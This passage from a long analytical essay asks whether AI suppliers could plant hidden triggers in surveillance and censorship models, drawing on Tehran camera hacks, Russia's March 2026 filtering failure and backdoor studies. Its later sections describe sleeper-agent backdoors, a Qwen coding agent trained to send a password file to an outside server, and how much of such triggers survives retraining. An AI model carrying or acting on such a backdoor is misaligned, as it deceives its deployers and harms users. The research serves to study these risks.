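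The order shows roughly what open denial can and can't do, though it wasn't about surveillance. It took effect quickly and needed no preparation inside the model, but American customers lost the models too. It wouldn't have stopped the surveillance offices, because all of them used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which the order didn't cover. A wider order could have covered those models, but it would have done much more harm to everyone else. No such order could have switched off the copies of GPT-OSS that Russian businesses use, if those copies run on Yandex's servers.

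Denial also depends on knowing who the customer is. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. US export law allowed this, even though the parent companies were on a Pentagon list of firms with likely links to China's army.

### Who sells surveillance AI to whom

The best trade data cover face recognition. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a 2023 working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that China is much more likely than other countries to export surveillance AI. In a 2024 Taipei Times article, they reported that the underlying data covered 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China exported to 83 countries and the United States to 57, but the number of deals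 was closer, at 238 and 211.

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other states to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Beraja and colleagues found no such bias in imports from the United States, though American firms may still have sold to autocracies. In a revised version, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) add that autocracies and weak democracies are also more likely to import surveillance AI at all.

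The link with unrest is evidence about the supplier's motive. A government that buys face recognition after a wave of protests wants to stay in power, and a supplier that sells it the cameras at that moment presumably has no objection. Beraja and colleagues suggest that China may be exporting its surveillance state along with the technology. If they are right, Beijing wants these systems to work, and a trigger that helped protesters escape them would undermine that goal. The data end in 2021, though, and don't cover the language models that censors now use.

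### Where access and motive meet

Russia fits the hypothesis fairly well that the supplier with the most access has the least motive. Chinese models account for more of the tokens on Yandex's platform than American ones do, but it is hard to see what Beijing would gain if Russian protesters could organise unseen. The United States would have more to gain, but its models account for only 7.5% of the tokens, all from business customers. Neither country is documented as having access to the police cameras.

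Repressive states in the Persian Gulf use American AI, which makes them an apparent counter-example. Microsoft reports that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates use AI, the highest rate in the world. Anthropic linked UAE government officials to a Claude account whose user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and compiled dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. The user of another account, apparently tied to the Israeli-Singaporean firm S2T, was building a platform to profile social-media users in Iran and the Gulf, probably for Arabic-speaking customers in the region. The platform was at the pilot stage when Anthropic found it.

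An American supplier can reach Gulf governments, but they are American partners, so Washington has little reason to disable their police surveillance. The Gulf is evidence against the idea that only China has access to repressive states, though it supports the broader point that suppliers tend to gain access to friendly states. Iran is a better counterexample because its security units used an adversary's model. However, they used it through a hosted service and lost access when Anthropic closed the accounts.

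Two things weaken the hypothesis. First, a friendly customer may have become an adversary by the time anyone wants to use a trigger. China might plant one as insurance against a future quarrel with Russia, although it would be risking a valuable partnership for a quarrel that may never come. Second, a trigger in an open-weight model also reaches users in friendly states. If China put one into Qwen with American users in mind, Russian businesses would get it too.

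Resale could carry a trigger further. The Atlantic Council reports that Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's AI effort, wants to sell AI to governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that can't afford to build their own. It is unclear whether buyers would get a copy of the model or only a service run from Russia. If they get a service, Moscow can monitor their use or refuse them, much as Anthropic can with Claude. If they get a copy of a "national" model built on Qwen, they also get anything that Alibaba trained into Qwen and that Russian retraining failed to remove. If that included a trigger, China would have access to a government that thought it was buying from Russia, possibly without either Beijing or the buyer knowing.

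## What blinding a surveillance network could achieve: Tehran's cameras

A supplier with access and a motive would still want to know how much a surveillance failure could achieve, and the nearest evidence comes from hacking. On 2 June 2022, the Mujahedin-e-Khalq (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group, announced that it had taken over thousands of surveillance cameras in Tehran.

### The hack of June 2022

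The MEK claimed that its supporters inside Iran had planned the operation for months and had taken control of more than 5,000 cameras, some near the supreme leader's office. It also claimed to have texted slogans to almost 600,000 residents. The news agency AFP, whose report SecurityWeek published as *Exiled Iran Group Claims Tehran Hacking Attack*, could not verify the claim.

An affiliate of Iranian state television acknowledged that cameras had been "disrupted", and a semi-official news agency quoted the city government as admitting the hack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iranian dissident group says it hacked 5,000 surveillance cameras in Tehran*. The Jerusalem Post reported that the disruption affected only part of the camera network. No official seems to have given a number, so the figure of 5,000 comes only from the attackers.

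It is also unclear what happened to the cameras. Fox News' *Anti-government protests have spread throughout Iran* reports that the MEK claimed to have "taken down" 5,000 of them, but the statement AFP quoted claimed only control. The group also published pictures that it said came from the cameras during the operation. If they did, at least some cameras were still working and the hackers were viewing their footage.

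Accounts conflict on how long the disruption lasted. The city government spoke of "a few minutes", but it was describing an internal computer system. According to The Jerusalem Post, Gholam Reza Jalali, the head of Iran's civil defence organisation, said that technicians had stopped services for several hours to find the fault and that "some" traffic cameras with a virus had quickly returned to service. Iran International's *Tehran's City Council Accuses Mossad, MEK For Last Week's Cyberattack* (2022) reported that five days after the attack, most municipal services were still offline and employees had orders not to switch on their computers. The chairman of the city council claimed that the attackers had only published a few insulting images and that the systems were running again. Both officials had reason to play down the damage. The cameras may well have recovered faster than the office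 computers, but only Jalali's statement supports this.

Iranians were already protesting that week over rising prices and a deadly building collapse in Abadan. The press coverage doesn't link the hack to larger protests, fewer arrests or anyone's escape. It's also unclear whether the cameras were recognising faces then. Experts disagree about whether Iran used face recognition even in the much larger protests later that year, according to the Stimson Center's *Resisting Iran's High-Tech War on Women*. The hack is therefore decent evidence that outsiders can disrupt part of a city's camera network, but there is hardly any evidence from it that doing so protects protesters.

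### Watching instead of blinding

Israel apparently used Tehran's cameras differently, to gather intelligence. After an Israeli air strike killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Israel had hacked nearly all of the city's traffic cameras years earlier and had been sending the encrypted images to its own servers. The News' *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. One camera showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials liked to park. Berman's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* adds that Israel used algorithms to work out the bodyguards' daily routines and that the CIA had a human source.

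Many outlets repeated this story, but most of them relied on the same two anonymous people. Michigan Public (2026) cites a senior Israeli defence official who also said that the cameras had helped locate Khamenei. He and the Financial Times' sources may have wanted to advertise Israeli skill. However, a senior Iranian lawmaker had already claimed in September 2025 that Israel had used the city's cameras to find a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Iran International reported. He too had a reason to blame the cameras, since the alternative was an informer among senior officials. It seems likely that Israel watched through Tehran's cameras, but the evidence that it had hacked nearly all of them is much weaker.

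An intelligence service with this kind of silent access would lose a lot by breaking the system. It gets new pictures every day, and the old ones become more useful as they reveal routines. A blackout stops the pictures and sends technicians looking for the cause, as happened in 2022. Suspicion alone seems to do less harm. Months before the strike, Iranian officials were publicly accusing Israel of using the cameras, and if the press reports are right, Israel could still watch through them on the day.

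The protests of January 2026 are a rough test of this preference. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026), an investigation for the journalism group Forbidden Stories, reports early estimates that Iranian forces killed more than 30,000 people in 48 hours. The Week's *Israel spent years hacking Iran's traffic cameras to monitor Khamenei's movement* (2026) notes that the cameras Israel was reportedly watching were also part of the system that identifies protesters. Yet no public report describes Israel shutting them down to help the crowds. Perhaps it couldn't, and disabling the cameras wouldn't have stopped the shooting. But if Israel could have shut them down, it chose to keep watching, and seven weeks later the cameras helped it find Khamenei.

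States do disrupt systems when their own forces are about to act. Shortly before the strike on Khamenei, Israel disrupted single components of several phone towers near his compound, so that his guards' phones seemed busy and nobody could warn them, according to The JC's *Israel spent years hacking nearly every traffic camera in Tehran*. The top American general said that US operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensor networks at the start of the war. Lawfare mentions a blackout caused by cyber operations during the American raid that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. In each case, the attacker needed the failure only for a short operation, whereas protesters need protection for as long as the police keep looking for them.

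The supplier of an AI model can have less to lose than a hacker. A face-recognition model on an isolated server sends no data back to its supplier, so a supplier whose only access is a trigger loses no intelligence by using it. The supplier's intelligence service might still object, because the search for the fault could uncover other access the service has.

In Iran, the supplier is the Russian company NtechLab. Abdelilah and Métézeau obtained contracts showing that it licensed its FindFace software, which Russian police also use, to an Iranian start-up in 2019. Later buyers included a company linked to suppliers of the Revolutionary Guards and the intelligence ministry. Some licences run for an "unlimited period", so NtechLab can't cut off those buyers by refusing to renew, and a hidden trigger would be one of its few ways to interfere. But Russia is Iran's partner, so here too the supplier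 with access has little motive to use one.

### What police face recognition does for a regime

The best evidence on how much a regime gains from working surveillance AI comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. It matches the contracts to a list of 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms and identifies 28,023 with police and other public-security agencies. It then compares prefectures, the administrative areas below the province, by quarter.

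A simple comparison would mislead, because police buy more face recognition after unrest. Places with a lot of it could look restless even if it worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest and which the police can't control. A statistical procedure chose the combinations of weather conditions and unrest elsewhere in China that best predicted local unrest. The researchers then asked whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more AI. Leaving out the control variables, their model is

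*Unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × Weather + β₃ × (Weather × AI)*

where *AI* is the stock of police face-recognition contracts from earlier periods and *Weather* is the amount of unrest the weather would predict. All three quantities are in standard deviations, a measure of how much they typically vary.

Beraja and colleagues estimated β₂ at about 0.92 and β₃ at about −0.23. One extra unit of favourable weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92 units in a prefecture with an average stock of AI, and by 0.69 units, or 25% less, in one with one standard deviation more AI. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, they put the reduction at half, though their coefficients imply slightly more. Cameras without AI had no detectable effect. If that holds elsewhere, disabling the recognition model might deprive the police of most of the benefit, even if every camera kept filming.

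Face recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools didn't have the same effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments. Past unrest didn't explain it either. But the weather was the only random part of the design. Police chose where to buy AI, and they may have adopted other methods of control at the same time. The basic estimate of β₃ is also imprecise and statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level, though its significance improves when the model accounts for population. And the contracts show only that police bought the software, not whether officers used it well.

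### Why one night is different

The study compares places that had built up different amounts of AI over several years, and none of them lost its AI suddenly. It therefore doesn't show whether switching off the AI for a night would allow the unrest it would otherwise have prevented that night. Dividing the effect by the roughly ninety days in each period wouldn't give a reliable figure for one night, because the effect may not be spread evenly over them.

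The cameras presumably work partly by deterrence. People stay at home because they expect to be recognised, and they would still expect it if the cameras failed secretly. A censorship failure is different, because users can see the forbidden posts. The supplier could announce the camera failure, but then the police would also hear of it and could send more officers. The cameras also help police over time to identify organisers, arrest them and learn who their friends are, and a one-night failure wouldn't free those prisoners or erase the police's files.

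Stored recordings also limit what a timed failure could achieve. An Iranian licence from 2020 covers software that can search stored video and identify "100 million faces" in under three seconds. Nima Fatemi, a security researcher who examined the documents for Forbidden Stories, points out that the authorities can process images later and arrest people once the streets are calm. If the failure had ended by the next morning, they could run the night's recordings through the same model then.

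A police force that has replaced patrols with software could be in more trouble than the average effect suggests if its cameras were blinded for a night. Chinese police hired fewer officers in the year after buying face recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Blinding the cameras would also matter far more on a night when the government might fall, if the supplier could recognise that night in time. I expect these effects to matter most against a police force that is already short of officers, and the events of January 2026 suggest that Iran's government was not short of them.

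### Twenty people on a watchlist

Selective blindness avoids some of these problems because it can last for months. In an example with assumed numbers, the police have a watchlist of 1,000 people, who all walk past cameras every day. The system has a 90% chance of matching each person on any given day, independently of the others and of previous days. A trigger hides 20 of these people completely.

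Without the trigger, the system would match 900 people on an average day, including 18 of the 20. The trigger would lower that average to 882. Chance alone would typically move the daily total by about nine, so a drop of 18 on a single day might not attract attention.

Besides checking the total, the police can list everyone the system has failed to match for several days in a row. An ordinary person on the watchlist has a 10% chance of escaping a match for one day, 1% for two days and 0.1% for three.

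| Days in a row without a match | Ordinary people on the list | Trigger users on the list | Trigger users' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 20 | 17% |
| 2 | about 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 3 | about 1 | 20 | 95% |

After three days, the list consists almost entirely of people using the trigger. In practice, it would also include people missing from the cameras because they were ill, travelling or in hiding. The police could narrow it by checking whose phones were still moving around the city. A trigger that works perfectly every day may therefore draw attention to its users.

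The 20 people can also be identified in other ways. Suppose that each day a phone gives away 60% of them, an informant 10%, a card payment 20%, and a second recognition system, unaffected by the trigger, 80%. If these chances are independent, the share who escape all four is

*0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 0.058*

or about one person in 20. Phones alone reduce the 20 to eight, informants to about seven and payments to about six, and the second system leaves one. If everyone left their phone at home and paid in cash, between three and four people would escape. The trigger prevents 18 matches a day in the first system, but in this example it keeps only a few people at most from being identified.

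Evidence from Iran suggests that these other channels are real, although it doesn't include the percentages. According to Fatemi, FindFace can draw up a "social map" of a person's contacts and record licence plates. Security forces have also used footage from cameras outside the municipal network. A bank's camera filmed a man named Mansur handing out protest leaflets, and agents used the footage to trace his 13-year-old daughter, Hasti, to her school. She was seriously injured when they pursued her. IranWire describes members of the Basij militia entering homes and businesses during the war of June 2025 to "inspect private cameras", and reports of forces taking hard drives. A trigger in the city's recognition model would not stop investigators from watching a shopkeeper's recording themselves.

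### The danger to the people a trigger protects

If the police discover a trigger that people wear, they can search their old recordings for everyone who wore it, which could expose months of use. FindFace would make this fairly easy for a trigger such as glasses. In a promotional video from 2021, the software listed whether each passer-by in a Tehran metro station was wearing glasses or a surgical mask or had a beard.

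The danger depends on how many other people wear the same thing. Suppose a million people pass the cameras and 20 of them are using the trigger on purpose. If one person in a thousand owns the same glasses, the search produces about 1,020 suspects. That gives the users some cover but puts a thousand strangers under suspicion. If only one in a million owns them, the search produces about 21 suspects, almost all of them users. A rarer trigger would endanger fewer bystanders but make the people the supplier meant to protect easier to identify.

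A trigger that has stopped working is also dangerous, because its user can't test it without walking past a police camera. If the adopter has disabled it by retraining or replacing the model, a user who doesn't know this may attend a meeting she would otherwise have avoided, and lead the police to everyone else there.

Somebody also has to tell the users what to wear, and any of them could then be forced to reveal it. If each of the 20 independently had a 2% chance of being arrested and revealing the secret, the chance that at least one would do so is *1 − 0.98²⁰*, or about 33%. The supplier could avoid this by training the model to ignore particular faces instead of special clothing. But those people would face a risk they had never agreed to, and if the police worked out which faces the model missed, they would have a list of the people it was protecting.

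A foreign trigger could also expose a protester to accusations of spying. WTOP's *Iran arrests suspect allegedly involved in Tehran hacking* (2022) reports that Iran arrested a suspect after the 2022 hack who, according to a semi-official news agency, worked for the city government and had links to foreign intelligence services. Nobody outside the government seems to have confirmed those links. FilterWatch's *Hackerwatch Report July December 2022* (2023) warns that when states use activist hacking as cover for their own operations, Iran has more reason to retaliate, even against dissidents. On 1 March 2026, the Revolutionary Guards sent Iranians a text message warning that they would treat any action that disrupted security as cooperation with the enemy. A protester caught wearing another state's trigger would have trouble convincing them that she wasn't working with that state, even if she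 had bought the glasses in a shop.

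## What happens when censorship suddenly fails

When censorship fails, blocked pages open and anyone online can read them, without having to wear anything. Russia's censorship failed this way in March 2026, apparently without any sabotage, and the effect was fairly similar to what a supplier's trigger might cause.

### How Russia filters its network

Russian internet providers must house filtering equipment known as TSPU, the Russian initials for "technical means of countering threats". The censorship agency Roskomnadzor controls it remotely. TSPU uses deep packet inspection, which examines the small packets in which data cross the internet to identify the type of traffic. According to *Фильтры переключают скорость*, an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, TSPU can't read the message inside a packet but can tell a messenger app from a blocked social network. It can then block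 the connection or slow it down.

China filters mainly at a few points on its border. Russia has thousands of filtering points close to its users, according to *Access Denied* (2026), a report by the Anti-Corruption Foundation, the opposition group that Alexei Navalny founded. One centre controls all of Russia's filtering points, so a bad set of rules could cause trouble across the country at once.

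Roskomnadzor planned to extend this equipment in 2026 with an AI filter costing 2.27 billion roubles. The Anti-Corruption Foundation found this figure on the trade site TAdviser, which described a machine-learning system for slowing particular kinds of traffic more precisely. Kommersant reports a much larger sum, 83.7 billion roubles, for a federal cybersecurity project, and the government plans to spend most of it on expanding and updating the filtering system. Rodeheffer notes in *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet* that Roskomnadzor's technical arm has confirmed it already uses AI to detect and block virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections that people use to get round censorship.

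### The night of 22 March 2026

On the night of 22–23 March 2026, many blocked sites became accessible in Russia. A telecoms industry source told Kommersant that the filtering equipment was overloaded because Roskomnadzor had been adding about 40,000 rules a day, compared with the usual 10,000 to 15,000. An overloaded filtering device (TSPU) switches to "bypass" mode and lets traffic through unfiltered.

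This explanation comes from one unnamed person, but it fits other evidence. Xynou's *Russia blocked Telegram* dates the start of blocking by many providers to 20 March, two days before the failure. Kommersant had also relayed a Russian Forbes report that overloaded devices were going into bypass and that WhatsApp and YouTube sometimes worked again. Forbes' source said nobody knew why the system was struggling. RTVI's *Власти нацелились взять под контроль весь трафик Рунета к 2030 году* reports that Roskomnadzor denied any difficulty but didn't explain why blocked services were opening.

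Kommersant doesn't report how long the failure lasted or which sites opened. The best measurements are for Telegram, a messaging app that many independent Russian media use to reach their readers. They come from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), whose volunteers test whether sites and apps work on their own connections. Afisha Daily's *В России ослабили блокировку Telegram* gives OONI's counts for 22 and 23 March, and Gazeta N1's *Дуров придумал, как замедлить трафик блокировщиков Telegram* gives the rate for 20 March. Later figures come from OSW, a Polish state think tank, and Meduza's *В России у части пользователей телеграм начал работать без VPN* (2026).

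| Date in 2026 | Telegram connections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 20 March | 35% |
| 22 March | 22% |
| 23 March | 45% |
| 1–10 April | as low as 5% |
| 16 April | 11% |

The success rate of attempts to reach Telegram doubled overnight, but more than half still failed, and the rate was only ten percentage points higher than three days before. Some of the jump may reflect a change in which volunteers ran tests. Within three weeks, Telegram was harder to reach than it had been before the censorship failed.

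When blocking fails on a few networks, the people who use them can mistake it for a national failure. On the evening of 16 April, users reported that Telegram had been working without a VPN for hours, and a Yandex executive said that even videos were loading. But OONI's success rate for that day was about the same as on the previous four days.

### Where an imported model could matter

An imported language model probably had nothing to do with the March failure. TSPU filters traffic by its destination and what it looks like from outside, and a language model adds little to that. The planned AI filter would presumably be a specialised model trained on traffic data. The Anti-Corruption Foundation names Russian companies among the suppliers of the filtering equipment and software, and also lists servers from the Chinese company Huawei. China might conceivably be able to access the system through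 those servers, but that would be hardware sabotage rather than a trigger in an AI model.

Content classification is different because a domestic platform such as VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, has to judge what a post means, and language models are good at that. Russian businesses already use Chinese models, though there is no public evidence that Russian censors do.

The two kinds of failure would also give Russians access to different material. If TSPU failed, they could reach foreign sites and exiled media, but VKontakte would still delete forbidden posts. If VKontakte's classifier failed, they could read what other Russians had written there, but the foreign sites would stay blocked. A trigger in an imported language model could cause mostly the second kind of failure, but the best experiment on uncensored access concerns the first.

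### Access without demand

For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months from late 2015 and gave a randomly chosen group free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half of those offered access didn't use it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

Some students were also temporarily encouraged to read foreign news, including through quizzes with small rewards for answers found there. They kept reading after the encouragement ended, so their low initial demand wasn't fixed. They knew more about censored events, trusted the government less and expressed different political intentions. The students passed some of what they learned to their roommates, but the effect was small. Chen and Yang concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many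 people gained access.

Eighteen months of access changed little, so one night would presumably change less, which is bad news for a supplier who only wants to lift the censorship. But the result may not fully apply to a sudden failure, because the students attended elite universities in fairly calm times and had to set up a tool, whereas a failed filter requires no effort from users. About half of Russians don't know how to use a VPN, according to estimates cited by Human Rights Watch (2025), and they would be the main people to gain from a failure.

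Demand for independent news in Russia also seems low in normal times, but it rises in a crisis. OSW's *The Great Russian Firewall* cites estimates that independent media regularly reached 6–9% of Russian adults in 2023. Their readership grew after the partial mobilisation of September 2022, during the mutiny of the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin in June 2023, and when Ukrainian troops entered the Kursk region in August 2024. In each case, people felt personally threatened and had a reason to look for news that state television wasn't giving them. If censorship failed during a similar crisis, the crisis could lead people to seek out uncensored news, as Chen and Yang's quizzes did.

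### When a new block sends people looking for more

On 29 September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied the consequences in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). They compared millions of actions by social-media users, including location-tagged Instagram posts, before and after the block. They also looked at downloads of VPN apps and views of Wikipedia pages that China blocked.

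After China blocked Instagram, roughly half of the mainland users Hobbs and Roberts could observe disappeared from the site, but most of the rest got around the block. The two researchers estimate that the block led millions of people to acquire VPNs. A VPN also gives access to other blocked sites, so many of these users joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. Users who had shown little interest in politics, and had only wanted to get back to their photographs, began to follow Chinese activists and read about forbidden subjects.

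The study is about censorship that suddenly tightened, so it doesn't show what happens when censorship fails. It is more relevant to what happens when censorship returns. If a failure lasted for weeks and people grew used to a service, blocking it again might push them to learn how to evade the censors. A failure of a few hours would be too short for people to get used to the service.

It also suggests that a trigger that blocks too much could do more lasting damage than one that blocks too little. If a classifier suddenly deleted recipes and football results, people uninterested in politics would be angry and might move to foreign services. But the platform would probably switch off the classifier within hours, and the supplier would have harmed the people it claimed to be helping.

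Evidence from Russia on this effect is mixed. In a March 2026 survey by the independent Levada Center, 20% of Russians said they used circumvention tools regularly and 16% sometimes, the same as a year before, according to Charter 97's *Будут ли в России протесты из-за блокировки Telegram и WhatsApp?* (2026). Between August and March, WhatsApp's share of users fell from 70% to 28%, while the share using Max, a state-backed messenger, rose from 6% to 42%, so many people apparently accepted the substitute. But OSW reports that VPN use is growing and is at least 40%, and WhatsApp's Android audience began to grow in October for the first time since the blocks, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp* рвануло вверх* (2026).

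The blocks reduced support for the authorities. Opposition to them rose from 41% to 55% in seven months, according to Charter 97. Levada Center's *Проблемы с мобильным интернетом и блокировка иностранных мессенджеров* (2026) reports that 69% of people who had trouble with mobile internet said it made their lives harder.

### China's lost weekend in November 2022

Censors can also lose control when too many people post at once. On 24 November 2022, a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, in western China, killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that Covid restrictions had hindered the rescue. Over the following weekend, crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and videos spread on Chinese platforms faster than censors could delete them. People mirrored the clips or filmed them off other screens, which made the copies harder for software to recognise. They also posted sarcastic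 strings of the word "good", and pictures of blank sheets of paper that a keyword list could hardly catch.

By Monday 28 November, police had filled the main protest sites, and searches for those places returned little about the protests. The website China Digital Times published leaked instructions for platforms to move to the highest level of emergency response. The censors had lost control for about a weekend, though banned material never disappeared completely.

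On 7 December, the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. The protests may have hastened this, but the policy was already failing against a more infectious variant and doing great economic damage. The weekend is still the best evidence that a short lapse can matter. People across the country were already angry about the same thing, and the forbidden videos appeared on apps they used every day. These conditions were all weaker when Russia's filters failed in March.

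It's harder to say what a trigger would have added. The protesters got their videos past the censors by improvising and by posting so many of them. A trigger that disabled the classifier might have left the videos up for longer, but it wouldn't have kept the police off the streets.

### One blind spot or a general breakdown

An example with assumed numbers shows how differently censors would notice the two kinds of failure. A platform publishes about a million posts an hour. Users try to post 10,000 banned items, and the classifier removes 9,000 of them. An auditor reads 200 randomly chosen published posts an hour.

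In a timed failure, removals fall from 9,000 an hour to zero, which an automatic alarm could catch in minutes. In selective blindness, the classifier misses one topic, which normally accounts for 50 banned posts an hour. It would usually have removed 45 of these, so removals fall from 9,000 to 8,955. Nobody would notice this drop, because the hourly total typically varies by about 95 by chance. The auditor has about a 1% chance of finding one of the 50 posts in any given hour and would need about four days on average to find one.

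Now suppose the topic attracts 10,000 posts an hour, or 1% of everything published. The auditor's chance of seeing at least one in an hour is *1 − 0.99²⁰⁰*, or about 87%. A blind spot can therefore stay hidden for days while few people use it, but probably not for long once many do. Censors who read the news would also search for the topic themselves.

If a date trigger disabled the platform's classifier, restoring last month's version might not help, because the older copy could contain the same trigger. The platform could instead return to keyword lists and human reviewers. If each reviewer read 200 posts an hour, it would need 5,000 on duty to read everything, so it would have to rely on crude lists or concentrate on accounts with many followers. That may be enough to stop much of the spread. *The Velocity of Censorship* (Zhu and colleagues, 2013) tracked sensitive users of the Chinese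 platform Weibo long before modern language models. Nearly 30% of the deletions it observed came within 5 to 30 minutes of posting, and about 90% within a day.

If the lists fail too, a platform can restrict posting, which is unpopular but doesn't require a working model. Weibo switched off comments for three days in 2012 after rumours of a coup.

Network censors also have fallbacks. Russia keeps an older system, Revizor, in case TSPU fails. It checks whether providers are blocking sites on the national blacklist, but it evidently didn't keep them all blocked in March. Roskomnadzor can still act quickly against a single target. In 2021, Navalny's team kept moving its election app to new addresses, and the Anti-Corruption Foundation says the agency often needed only minutes to find and block each one.

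### When a few hours would matter

A few hours without censorship help most when people need one short piece of information and can act on it at once. Navalny's app, for example, told voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party, and his team published the names only shortly before the vote. Apple and Google removed the app under Russian pressure. If it had been open to everyone on the eve of the election, some people would have voted differently.

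An election also has a known date, which suits a date trigger. But the authorities know the date too and can put extra reviewers on duty. Nobody can set a date trigger years in advance for a mutiny or a fire. A trigger phrase can be used at any time, but somebody has to be ready to post it.

Even good timing may not be enough. Telegram was still available in Russia during Prigozhin's mutiny, and he used it to call on regular troops to join him. They didn't, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. People could hear him, so censorship wasn't what stopped him.

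As a last resort, the government can also shut down the network, and a trigger in a content classifier can't make posts available to people who have no connection. Russian law now obliges operators to cut connections whenever the FSB security service demands it, and the final text doesn't require the service to name a threat. In March 2026, the authorities blocked mobile internet in parts of Moscow and St Petersburg for almost three weeks, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). In some shutdowns, a "whitelist" of approved sites remains available, so banks and state services can keep working while everything else is blocked.

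A government is most likely to shut down the internet on the night when a few hours without censorship would matter. The shutdown would hurt business and anger the public, which a hostile supplier might count as a partial success. On 29 March, police detained at least 14 people in Moscow at a protest against internet restrictions, and the authorities banned such protests in at least 40 cities. But Roskomnadzor's blocks and shutdowns had provoked that anger without foreign help.

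## Whether a trigger survives the adopter's retraining

A supplier who plants a trigger for a future election or uprising may have to wait years to use it, and the adopter will probably retrain the model in the meantime. The best-known experiment on whether backdoors survive further training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues published in January 2024. One of their language models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

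Hubinger's team then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the models against it. None of these methods worked reliably. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly, which would make the bad behaviour harder to find in tests.

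Safety training is a poor stand-in for an adopter's retraining, so that result is less encouraging for a supplier than it sounds. Hubinger's team wanted a better-behaved assistant, whereas a ministry wants the model to do a new job with its own data. Later researchers have therefore planted a trigger, retrained the model as an unsuspecting adopter would, and measured how much of the trigger's effect remained. They found that ordinary retraining can remove most of the effect, though the results vary enormously.

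### A coding agent retrained in two stages

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) followed a trigger through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They used three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, as agents that find and fix software bugs. The trigger was a short comment in the code, and the hidden behaviour was an attempt to send a file of passwords to an outside server.

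They divided 9,094 recorded sessions of an agent at work into five sets by task, so that no task used to plant the trigger came up again in the adopter's fine-tuning or in the final test. This makes the experiment fairly realistic, because a supplier would rarely see an adopter's data. However, the simulated supplier did know what kind of work the model would do and what software would surround it.

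The simulated adopter fine-tuned each model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 successful sessions. It then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks from another collection, rewarding the model for fixing the fault. Neither stage included the trigger. Zhan and colleagues tested the models on 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without it.

Every ordinary trigger worked on 100% of triggered prompts before retraining. The researchers also prepared other versions before release so that the trigger would last longer.

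| Model | Ordinary trigger, after fine-tuning | Ordinary trigger, after reinforcement learning | Prepared trigger, after fine-tuning | Prepared trigger, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Nearly all the erasure happened during fine-tuning. Results changed by only one or two prompts in a hundred during reinforcement learning, which could easily be chance. A likely reason is that the reward depended only on fixing the fault and the trigger never appeared, so nothing penalised the hidden behaviour. Reinforcement learning also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) one hundredth of that used in fine-tuning. A longer round or a higher learning rate might have removed more.

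Reinforcement learning might also have made the trigger stronger. When the trigger appeared at the first possible point in a session, the 30B model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which could be chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, the 7B model's rate rose from 51% to 70%, which is less likely to be chance. Zhan and colleagues say the cause of these increases is unresolved.

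Further training could still weaken a trigger that had survived fine-tuning. Another 3,100 updates on the same sessions lowered the 7B model's rate only from 20% to 17%. Starting from about that point, a further 3,100 updates on sessions the model had never seen lowered it to 2%. The new sessions were failed attempts at the tasks, so their novelty may not fully explain the drop. Still, a censor who retrains on new posts every month is more like an adopter who trains on new data than one who reuses the same data.

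In the earlier version of the experiment, where the supplier's and adopter's data partly overlapped, an ordinary trigger still worked after fine-tuning 40% of the time in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model. A supplier who can guess what the adopter will train on may therefore have a better chance of keeping a trigger working than the table suggests.

The result that should worry a supplier most is that the 30B model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard test of software repair before the trigger was planted, but only 6.7% afterwards. Few adopters would choose a model that had become so much worse, so the experiment doesn't show that a trigger can survive in a large model that somebody would want to use. The two smaller models solved none of the tasks even before planting, so the test couldn't show whether planting damaged them too. A state with a whole laboratory might avoid the damage,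 but Zhan and colleagues didn't test that.

### Why other experiments found different results

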